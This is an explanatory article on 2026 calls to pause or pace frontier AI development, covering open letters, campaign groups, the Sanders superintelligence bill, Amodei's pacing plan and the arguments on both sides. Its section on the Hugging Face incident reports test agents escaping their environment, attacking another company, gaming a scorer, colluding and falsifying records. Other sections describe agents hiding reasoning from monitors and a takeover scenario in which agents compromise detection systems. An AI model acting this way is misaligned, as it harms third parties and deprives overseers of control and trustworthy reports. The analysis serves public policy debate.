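# Pressure on AI developers to pause or restrain releases: the arguments, the secrecy objection and the role of the media

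## What are AI developers being asked to hold back, and who is asking?

Since 2023, scientists, campaigners and politicians have pressed the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at any given time, to slow down, stop or let outsiders check their work. These companies are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Google, with its subsidiary Google DeepMind; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. By the summer of 2026, much of the pressure came from inside these companies. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on his own industry to slow down, and, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk quickly backed him.

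People who want developers to slow down are asking for restraint at different stages of making and releasing a model. Researchers first work out methods. Then, in a training run, thousands of specialised chips spend weeks or months adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model performs well. The finished weights are a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model. The company can keep the model for its own staff, offer it to a few customers, offer it to everyone over the internet while keeping the file on its own machines, or publish the file for anyone to download.

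### Where a developer can hold back

Holding back at any one of these points still lets other activity continue. For example, the campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants governments to consider limits on publishing new training algorithms, because a single good idea can make training much more efficient for everybody. It cites the transformer, the design behind virtually all recent progress. Such a limit would keep a new idea from rivals, but the company that had the idea could still use it, and existing models would be unaffected.

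Most demands for a halt target training runs, partly because their size is measurable, usually as the number of arithmetic operations used. PauseAI sets its limit at 10^25 operations, 10^12 parameters, or capabilities likely to exceed those of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in early 2023. A halt to training leaves finished models in service and allows research to continue. Since better algorithms let developers do more with the same computing power, models that stay just under a fixed limit can still become more capable each year.

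Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, between training and release. This stage matters more than it did in 2023 because developers now use their models to help build the next ones. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude was writing the large majority of the code merged into its codebase, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Withholding a model from the public does not slow that work if the company's engineers can still use it, so restraint at this stage means denying staff access too. OpenAI did this in July 2026 with an unreleased research model that had helped to hack another company, Hugging Face, during a test. It deactivated and encrypted the model and cut off researchers' access, though it still had the know-how to train another.

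A limited release gives a model to selected users first, or only to them. Nolan reports that OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after US officials judged its capabilities worrying. A limited release keeps a capability from most would-be abusers, but the selected users still have it, and so does the developer, who can meanwhile train the successor. Withholding a general release has the same limitation, but it has the advantage that a company can withdraw a hosted model. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, then restored access.

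Nobody can take back published weights. Withholding them restricts a developer little, since it can still train, use and sell the model. The protest group Stop AI wants to ban open release of large models. Anthropic, which keeps its own weights closed, wrote in the summer of 2026 that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, as the programmer Simon Willison noted.

Companies have sometimes covered both training and deployment in a single promise. In 2023 Anthropic undertook to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind, a pledge that Senator Bernie Sanders's office quotes in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. These are very different commitments, because a company that only delays deployment can keep training.

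### From publishing tests to banning superintelligence

In rough order of strictness, the main demands are these:

1. Publish tests. Developers disclose how they check their models and what has gone wrong, and otherwise carry on. In New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lawmakers behind three state laws treated recent reports of AI agents hacking real companies as a warning shot.
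2. Delay a release. A model stays off the market until an auditor or regulator has examined it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, goes some way towards this with independent audits and a government power to step in when a model poses catastrophic risk.
3. Pace. Developers let capabilities grow more slowly, so that safety work can keep up, without halting.
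4. Pause. Developers stop training or releasing more capable models, for a set time or until certain conditions hold.
5. Ban superintelligence, meaning AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

The demands are ordered by how much each would ultimately forbid, not by how much it would disrupt a company in the short term. A six-month pause would immediately stop the next training run, whereas a ban on superintelligence alone would let developers keep training better models until they reached that threshold.

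In public debate, "pause" has been used for most of the items on this list. Axios used the headline *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* for a report on people who had demanded a "prohibition". Fortune (2023) did the reverse and put "6 month ban" in the web address of its story on a six-month pause. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* describes a call for a ban, then quotes one of its supporters, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who denies that it is "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and calls it a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Campaigners blur the terms too. PauseAI says in its list of common questions that it wants a "ban" on more powerful general systems until developers know how to build them safely.

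Other uses of "pause" are looser still. When Altman said in July 2026 that OpenAI had "paused" its testing, he meant that the company was repairing the security of its test environments. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on data centres, the buildings that house AI companies' computers. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders' office, cited in support people who had instead asked for a pause in AI development. Readers learn very little from hearing that somebody "supports a pause" unless they also know which activity would stop and what would allow it to start again.

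### Open letters and street protests

The best-known request for a pause came in March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Its *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI lab to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" at once, and not to start again for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the labs could not arrange that quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit compliance.

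The letter had more than 1,100 signatures when Fortune reported on it and has since gathered 31,810. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that somebody had maliciously added names to the list before the official launch. It also said it was not asking anyone to stop all AI research or withdraw products already on the market.

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter text with no end date. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a "prohibition" on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. It does not name anyone to judge whether either condition holds, so the prohibition could last a few years or for ever. Axios counted more than 800 signatures at launch,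 including those of the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. The Institute had almost 65,000 signatures by the end of that month and 134,015 by August 2026.

Campaign groups have made more detailed demands, and they disagree with one another. PauseAI wants a treaty among all members of the United Nations and an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the power to approve or refuse both large training runs and deployments. Under its proposal, nobody could train a general system more powerful than GPT-4, a level every frontier model of 2026 far exceeds, without a guarantee of its safety. The ban would be permanent if such a guarantee proved impossible.

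Stop AI, founded in 2024, wants a permanent government ban on artificial general intelligence rather than a pause. It also wants governments to destroy every existing general-purpose model at or above the level of GPT-4 and disband companies that make only such models. It would first limit training to 10^25 operations, then phase out any neural network trained with more than 10^12, which an ordinary laptop can perform in seconds. Taken literally, the lower limit would outlaw much software that nobody considers dangerous. Most of the AI safety movement has worked with companies and governments, but Stop AI favours civil disobedience (UnHerd, 2026).

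A third campaign, Stop The AI Race (2026), chose a demand that chief executives could accept without falling behind rivals. For a march in San Francisco in June 2026, it asked each of them to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other lab did the same. By July the organiser, Michael Trazzi, had added China to the condition, and he expected about 200 people from 13 groups to march. After Amodei and Altman publicly backed government intervention in September, he dropped the condition, at least locally. The next march was to call on San Francisco's mayor and board of supervisors to declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause within the city.

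### The Sanders proposal

Sanders announced his plan to ban superintelligence on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. He and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. The bill had no number that day, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

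The two lawmakers' bill combines several of these restrictions. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules in place. After that, developers would have to file plans with the department before building an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one. They would also need a federal charter and have to open their systems, staff and facilities to regulators. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could lose their charters and have to surrender their technology for destruction. Casar added that the bill would outlaw "AI building AI", which would extend the restrictions to research, and stressed that it would not pause all AI.

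How much the proposed ban would cover depends on how it defines superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* gives the wording of 23 September, under which a system must exceed human performance "across most domains". Both versions also cover AI able to disempower humanity. Frontier models of 2026 arguably already meet the looser test, in which case the ban would apply to current products as well as future ones.

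Some employees of the companies that would be bound by Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence have endorsed it. An Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), names two: Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. According to the same story, the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

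### "Pacing the Frontier"

Two months earlier, far more employees had signed a far milder request. On 28 July 2026 staff of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in full in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and institutional tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that society may one day need more time, that no company or country is in a position to slow down alone, and that the means to slow down together do not yet exist. On the ladder above, this request sits below pacing itself, because the employees asked for the tools to be developed but did not ask anyone to use them.

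The letter opened with 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous, according to akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, a saved copy of the list. The total rose to 1,224 a day later and 1,324 by early August. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed. Altman did not, though he told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. The signatories were a small minority of staff, but an unusual number of them were senior. An early tally quoted by thezvi, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, puts them at 9.8% of Anthropic's workforce, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

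Some news reports overstated the request. *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*, an AFP story in The Straits Times, said the employees wanted Washington to help "slow down the release" of the most advanced models, although the letter contains no request about releases. 6abc's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), which carried a CNN report, said they were urging the government to slow development so that safety measures could catch up, though the next sentence quoted the letter's actual words about tools. Other reports described the request accurately. Stan (2026) wrote in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, "It is not a call to stop," and Nolan likewise wrote that nobody was asking any company to slow down at the moment.

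The slip matters because the signatories disagree about this point. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed but said he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary. A colleague who posts as viemccoy also signed, and said he was not in favour of stopping. Leo Gao, also at OpenAI, thinks people must coordinate to slow down to survive, and Micah Carroll wants the option of an indefinite ban on AI development at short notice. thezvi thinks the drafters left the text vague on purpose so that people with all these views could sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks AI could wipe out humanity, called the result "softpedaling".

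## Why do people want AI developers to slow down?

People who want restraint, from the cautious signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" to those who would ban superintelligence, draw on four arguments. First, safety research needs time, and rapid growth in capabilities is leaving less of it. Second, each company gains from speed while everyone shares the danger, so companies will not slow down unless they are pressured. Third, some failures would be permanent. Fourth, the public never agreed to take the risk. A person can accept one of these arguments and reject the rest, and they do not all support the same remedy. Since the summer of 2026, much of the debate has focused on an attack that OpenAI's models carried out on another company.

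### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer without a person directing each step. Hundreds of these agents got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI, a customer, contacted it to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July.

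OpenAI invited researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged about 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce answers to their test problems without solving them. Judging by their written reasoning, most of those that attacked Hugging Face wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them. Ajeya Cotra, who joined the investigation, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she had not expected some agents to accept failure on their own tasks to help the group, or some to try to falsify the records of what they had done. About 7% of the records she and her colleagues examined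 contained falsified actions.

Amodei acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the attack hurt nobody and cost little. But the agents also obtained credentials that exposed some of OpenAI's internal data to the public internet, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

The outside investigation had serious limits. OpenAI set its terms, confined it to one week of a two-month episode, and let the researchers into its offices for only a few days. There was too much material to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the AI analysis "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. The researchers did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes them admitting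 that they might not have noticed if it had. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the explanation of the agents' behavior.

Other developers have had similar trouble on a smaller scale. In May 2026 METR published a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes by inventing results or hiding what they had done, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

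### Time for safety research

Some people want AI developers to slow down because they think safety research needs more time. They argue that developers cannot yet reliably make a model pursue what people intend (a problem called alignment) or tell when they have failed, and that capabilities are improving faster than the methods for doing either. On this view, a much more capable model with the same faults could cause a catastrophe, but researchers could fix the faults first if capabilities grew more slowly.

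Plenty of direct evidence shows that the methods for training a model to behave well fall short, and some of it comes from OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, describes two such methods. The first is to reward good behaviour during training, which works in the average case but may not carry over to unfamiliar situations. The Hugging Face agents, for example, kept to a rule against manipulating people while breaking other limits that OpenAI had taught them elsewhere. The second is to build on patterns of good behaviour in the text from which the model first learned. Intensive training towards difficult goals can weaken these patterns, until the model adapts its well-meaning thoughts to fit whatever achieves the goal.

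OpenAI's main way of catching such failures is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Pachocki reports that this is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise those messages, which gives models an incentive to hide things. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at working without writing it out. Pachocki says GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but he believes that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep growing its models at full speed for much longer. In a post that Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company has no plan yet for aligning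 superintelligence and is not clearly on track to find one.

Whether capabilities will keep advancing faster than safety work depends largely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems. Amodei thinks this is the main reason AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. OpenAI's measurements, which Fortune (2026) reported in September, support part of the claim. In mid-August the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025, and several teams had stopped holding troubleshooting sessions because agents handled much of that work. But people still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. AI is measurably speeding up AI research, but an AI system that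 builds its successor without human help remains a forecast. Pachocki strongly expects progress to lead to recursive self-improvement, and he bases this on internal results that outsiders cannot check.

The argument for slowing down depends most on the prediction that extra time would make AI safer. When the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in 2023, Amodei thought the idea made little sense, because nobody had a good answer to the question "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or hacking. He writes that using them to study the dangers of advanced AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now sees a use for the time, because current models misbehave in ways that researchers can observe, provoke and try to correct. He thinks an extra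 year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the extra time for alignment, more careful operations, testing, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

His answer is stronger for 2026 than his dismissal is for 2023. The 2023 letter did propose using the time to write shared safety protocols and have outside experts audit them. That work didn't require a capable agent to study, and in September 2026 Pachocki was still hoping for "shared safety bars".

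Pachocki also raises a real problem with a long halt, which is that advances in safety have usually been tied to advances in capability. His examples include training on human feedback, which made the early AI assistants usable, and chain-of-thought monitoring, which became possible only once models could reason in writing. If that pattern holds, safety researchers will at some point run out of things to learn from the current models. This is a better reason to move in steps, studying each new model at length, than to rush to the next one. Nobody has measured how much a year of study would achieve. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that he expects it to take many years to make the risk very small.

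### Why companies do not slow down by themselves

Suppose two companies both fear what their next models might do. If one slows down alone, it loses customers, investors and researchers to the other, and the dangerous model still arrives at almost the same time. If the other slows down, the first can take the lead by carrying on. So each does better by keeping up its speed whatever the other does, although both would be safer if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. On this argument, restraint has to come from outside the companies or from an agreement that binds everyone.

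Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, comes close to describing his own company in these terms. He writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to remain at the frontier, but adds that greatly accelerating AI research is not necessarily the right thing for researchers to do collectively. In a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind* (2026), Mowshowitz concludes from this that developers can steer progress and have so far largely steered it towards self-improvement.

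Anthropic is under the same pressure. Amodei warns of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". The media scholar Dave Karpf agrees with him in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), but points out that Anthropic is winning this race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In a companion piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that Amodei has not been concerned enough to delay the sale.

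There is some evidence that AI companies sometimes hold back without being forced to. Amodei has long argued for a "race to the top", in which one company's good practice spreads because recruits and customers reward it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. OpenAI has also interrupted some of its own training after security failures. Even so, the evidence suggests that competition limits how much companies will give up, and for how long.

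Pressure on a single company may therefore mostly help its rivals. Campaigners who accept this argument have good reason to press all the leading developers together, as Stop The AI Race did when it asked each chief executive for a promise that depended on the others.

### Failures that nobody could undo

Engineers usually make a technology safer by learning from accidents, which works only if people can still correct the mistake afterwards. Many of those who want restraint believe that advanced AI could cause a failure that nobody could correct, by killing everyone or permanently taking control of the future away from humanity. If so, developers have to work out how to make such a system safe before they build it. A delay is worthwhile when the reduction in the chance of disaster, multiplied by the size of the loss, outweighs the drawbacks of waiting. Because the loss would be nearly total,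 even a small reduction in that chance would justify a delay with serious drawbacks.

This argument depends on forecasts far more than the others, because no AI failure so far has been irreversible on anything like this scale. Cotra describes how one might happen. Agents inside an AI company set up a hidden operation and compromise the systems meant to detect it. They draw in newer models as the company builds them, and the company hands those models more and more of its work. By the time anyone notices, governments and armies may depend on the models too.

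Cotra thinks that agents will probably be capable of the opening move, the hidden operation, within about six months of the attack. She also wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was comparing its seriousness with that of the much simpler cheating six months earlier, not giving a probability. Amodei's forecast is less extreme but also near-term. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned than this one, could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. According to Axios, Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. These people are well informed, but their numbers are judgements that no experiment has tested.

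The Hugging Face incident is relevant to one part of the argument, the hope that a smaller accident will give enough warning. OpenAI took a week to notice what its agents had done, even though they were trying to deceive an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people. Agents that set out to deceive human investigators might leave much less evidence, so Cotra doubts that the next warning will be as clear.

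Waiting also does permanent harm. Amodei says his father died of a disease for which researchers found a cure a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need powerful, well-aligned AI to protect computer networks and stop rogue agents built by others. He adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. Anyone arguing for a delay therefore has to give some estimate of how much risk it would remove, though neither point shows that a delay would be wrong.

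### Who agreed to this?

The fourth argument is about authority more than danger. A company normally may not expose people to a serious risk without their consent or permission from someone accountable to them. AI developers acknowledge that their work carries such a risk, but nobody has asked the people who would bear it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused his former employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now leads the AI Futures Project, told The Indian Express that a corner shop has to meet safety rules before it can sell a hot sandwich, while OpenAI can run thousands of agents with "no oversight, no requirements, no licensing".

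Kokotajlo overstates this a little. Three American states have passed safety laws for frontier models, and federal officials had already persuaded OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. But the Hugging Face agents were running in an internal test, which restrictions on releases don't cover. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, who wants to require companies to report incidents, complained that he could not tell whether the attack was unprecedented, because companies still choose what to report.

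Developers did take these risks without asking the public, but whether the risks are large enough to require consent is again partly a forecast. The argument also does not lead directly to a slowdown. If the objection is that nobody with public authority made the decision, a legislature could meet it by debating the matter and voting for full speed. The need for consent supports a slower pace mainly because public decisions take time. Amodei makes this point when he lists public deliberation among the things that pacing would allow.

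### Amodei's plan for pacing

Amodei's September essay set out a plan in three steps, and only the first binds Anthropic by itself:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives a team of outside assessors lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this immediately.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
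3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

The Argentine news site Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops. They could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, and although the company could remove sensitive details, it could not cut a finding for being unfavourable. Infobae says the plan's main weakness is that letting outsiders watch does not itself slow development, and that any actual slowdown depends on others. Competitors would need the US government to exempt them from antitrust law before they could agree on limits, and a global limit on self-improvement, which Amodei compares to the Cold War treaties on nuclear missiles, would need China's participation.

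Amodei likens embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties on a bank that ignores them. An evaluator invited by a company can publish a damning report but cannot order anyone to stop.

Amodei's second essay, at the end of November, went some way towards meeting that objection. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he proposed that Congress write five principles into law:

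1. **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would publish serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations that they license, would test every frontier model.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** All frontier companies would have to give the access that Anthropic has volunteered.
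4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** After building a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. An agency could lengthen the wait.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match, as Lifland describes his position.

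He also wants the government to be able to block both releases and internal use when a model poses an unacceptable risk to the public, which would supply the penalty that Karpf found missing. Most of his other proposals would make developers more open but not slower. The waiting period is the plan's most concrete way to slow them down, and Anthropic has adopted a short version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving capabilities. Anthropic would accept 60 to 90 days if its competitors did the same, and the difference gives a rough idea of how much competition matters.

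### Pacing or stopping

Many of the people most worried about AI think this is far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares the AI companies to a driver in thick fog who knows that the Grand Canyon is somewhere nearby, and says the driver should stop the car. He had taken the September essay as an offer to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to about 50, but after reading the second one he revised the 50 to 85.

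Häggström calculates that if it takes six more generations of Claude before nobody can stop the process, six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. He calls this generous because it assumes that the company makes no other progress while it waits. Lifland used a forecasting model without that assumption and got shorter delays. If developers kept to the 14-day wait throughout, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, those delays would grow to about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. Postponing the main training run by six weeks while research continued would gain only two or three days. Lifland's estimates are midpoints of very wide ranges and depend on how the model represents research that nobody has yet automated. But they suggest that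 repeated waits gain much less time than their combined length, since other research continues during each wait.

Amodei gives three reasons for refusing to stop altogether: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are too great to give up, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. A verifiable global agreement would address only the first reason, so his disagreement with the critics is not only about China. Häggström, Soares and Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky do not share his confidence that companies can learn to build superintelligence safely in the time they would have. PauseAI puts the burden of proof on developers by demanding a guarantee of safety.

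The critics disagree about what a company should do if its rivals carry on. In November 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander argued against the view that OpenAI and Anthropic should stop unilaterally and raise awareness, which its supporters shorten to SURA. Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticized his argument in replies. Häggström sides with them, on the principle that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. But if China was determined to race regardless, he would have American developers start again, as slowly as they could without losing.

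## Why do others oppose slowing down?

The most powerful opponent of a slowdown is the Trump administration. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei published his first essay, a reporter in Ireland asked Donald Trump whether the industry should slow down. Trump replied that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) also quotes his post from the next day that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that he told a Los Angeles conference by phone, "The robots are not going to be taking over the world", and called the whole thing "a hoax".

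Some of Trump's other remarks were milder. Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reports that he accepted a need for some regulation, without giving details, and predicted that AI would be "more good than bad, but by a lot".

Apart from competition with China, the administration's main concern is economic growth. Fox News' *Trump calls for federal AI standards, end to state 'patchwork' regulations* quotes Trump describing AI investment as a "Major Growth Engine" that state laws threaten to undermine. It also quotes Vice President JD Vance, who said in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

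David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, told the companies that if their unreleased models frightened them, they should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that if they did not, he would take their warnings as a bid for regulatory capture (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). He is right that no law prevents Anthropic from waiting before it trains its next model, but he ignores the prisoner's dilemma the companies face. Sacks also pointed out that companies face enormous liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. That gives them a reason to be careful about harms they could afford to pay for, but much less reason to worry about a disaster that would bankrupt them or leave nobody to sue them.

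At the end of September the administration turned this preference for self-restraint into a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six technology executives signed it, including Amodei, Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Their companies are to set up internal controls, have a separate team check them, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. None of these measures limits how fast capabilities grow. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

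### Benefits that arrive late

A delay postpones the good that AI would do as well as the harm. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread concern about existential risk, gives the most detailed version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He points out that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and that superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths. He compares building it to a risky operation that may kill a patient with severe heart disease, who will die of the disease without it. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which critics often use.

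Bostrom adds that waiting harms some people more than others. Many 85-year-olds would not live through a ten-year wait for a safer system that a healthy 30-year-old could expect to survive. The poor and the sick also have less to lose and more to gain from an earlier release. If governments give extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of social justice recommend, Bostrom thinks they should accept an earlier date than the average citizen would choose.

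Growth matters for similar reasons. The American economy has grown by about 2% per person a year for 150 years, which doubles incomes every 35 years. Some economists think that advanced AI could raise the rate to 10%, which would double them every seven years.

Supporters of a pause can reply that hospitals and drug companies could keep the models they already have and find new uses for them. The pause would delay only the additional benefit of the next models. New drugs also have to go through clinical trials, and if trials slow medicine down more than a shortage of ideas does, a year without new models would delay cures by less than a year. These points reduce the harm from a delay but don't eliminate it, and anyone who wants a delay has to show that it would improve safety enough to justify the remaining harm.

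### An illustration: what a year's delay has to achieve

The trade can be put into rough numbers. With 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of everyone alive. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent a fraction *f* of these deaths. Delaying it by a year then costs the lives of *f* × 0.75% of the population. Extinction would kill everybody, so cutting its probability by one percentage point saves 1% of the population on average. For people now alive, a year's delay therefore breaks even when it cuts the chance of extinction by about

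*f* × 0.75 percentage points.

If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the delay has to cut the risk by 0.375 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.625%. If AI would prevent a tenth of them, 0.075 percentage points is enough.

The result depends heavily on how large the risk is to begin with, and much of the disagreement about a pause is about that number. At 10%, the low end of Hubinger's estimate, a year of safety work would need to remove only about a thirteenth of the risk to justify the delay, even if AI would prevent every death. But someone who puts the risk at 0.1% should reject the delay if AI would prevent more than about 13% of deaths, because waiting would then lose more lives than removing the risk completely would save.

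The calculation leaves out three important things.

- **Future people.** Extinction would also prevent everyone who might live later from being born, whereas a year of ordinary deaths would not. Counting these people lowers the break-even point, perhaps enormously, and favours delay. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile on this view if they reduced existential risk.
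- **Life-years.** Most people who die of disease are old. If a cure would give them 10 more years on average, while extinction would take 40 years from the average person, the break-even point falls to a quarter of its value. This also favours delay. But if AI could keep everyone young for centuries, a person who died while waiting would lose about as much as a person killed by AI, and the adjustment would disappear.
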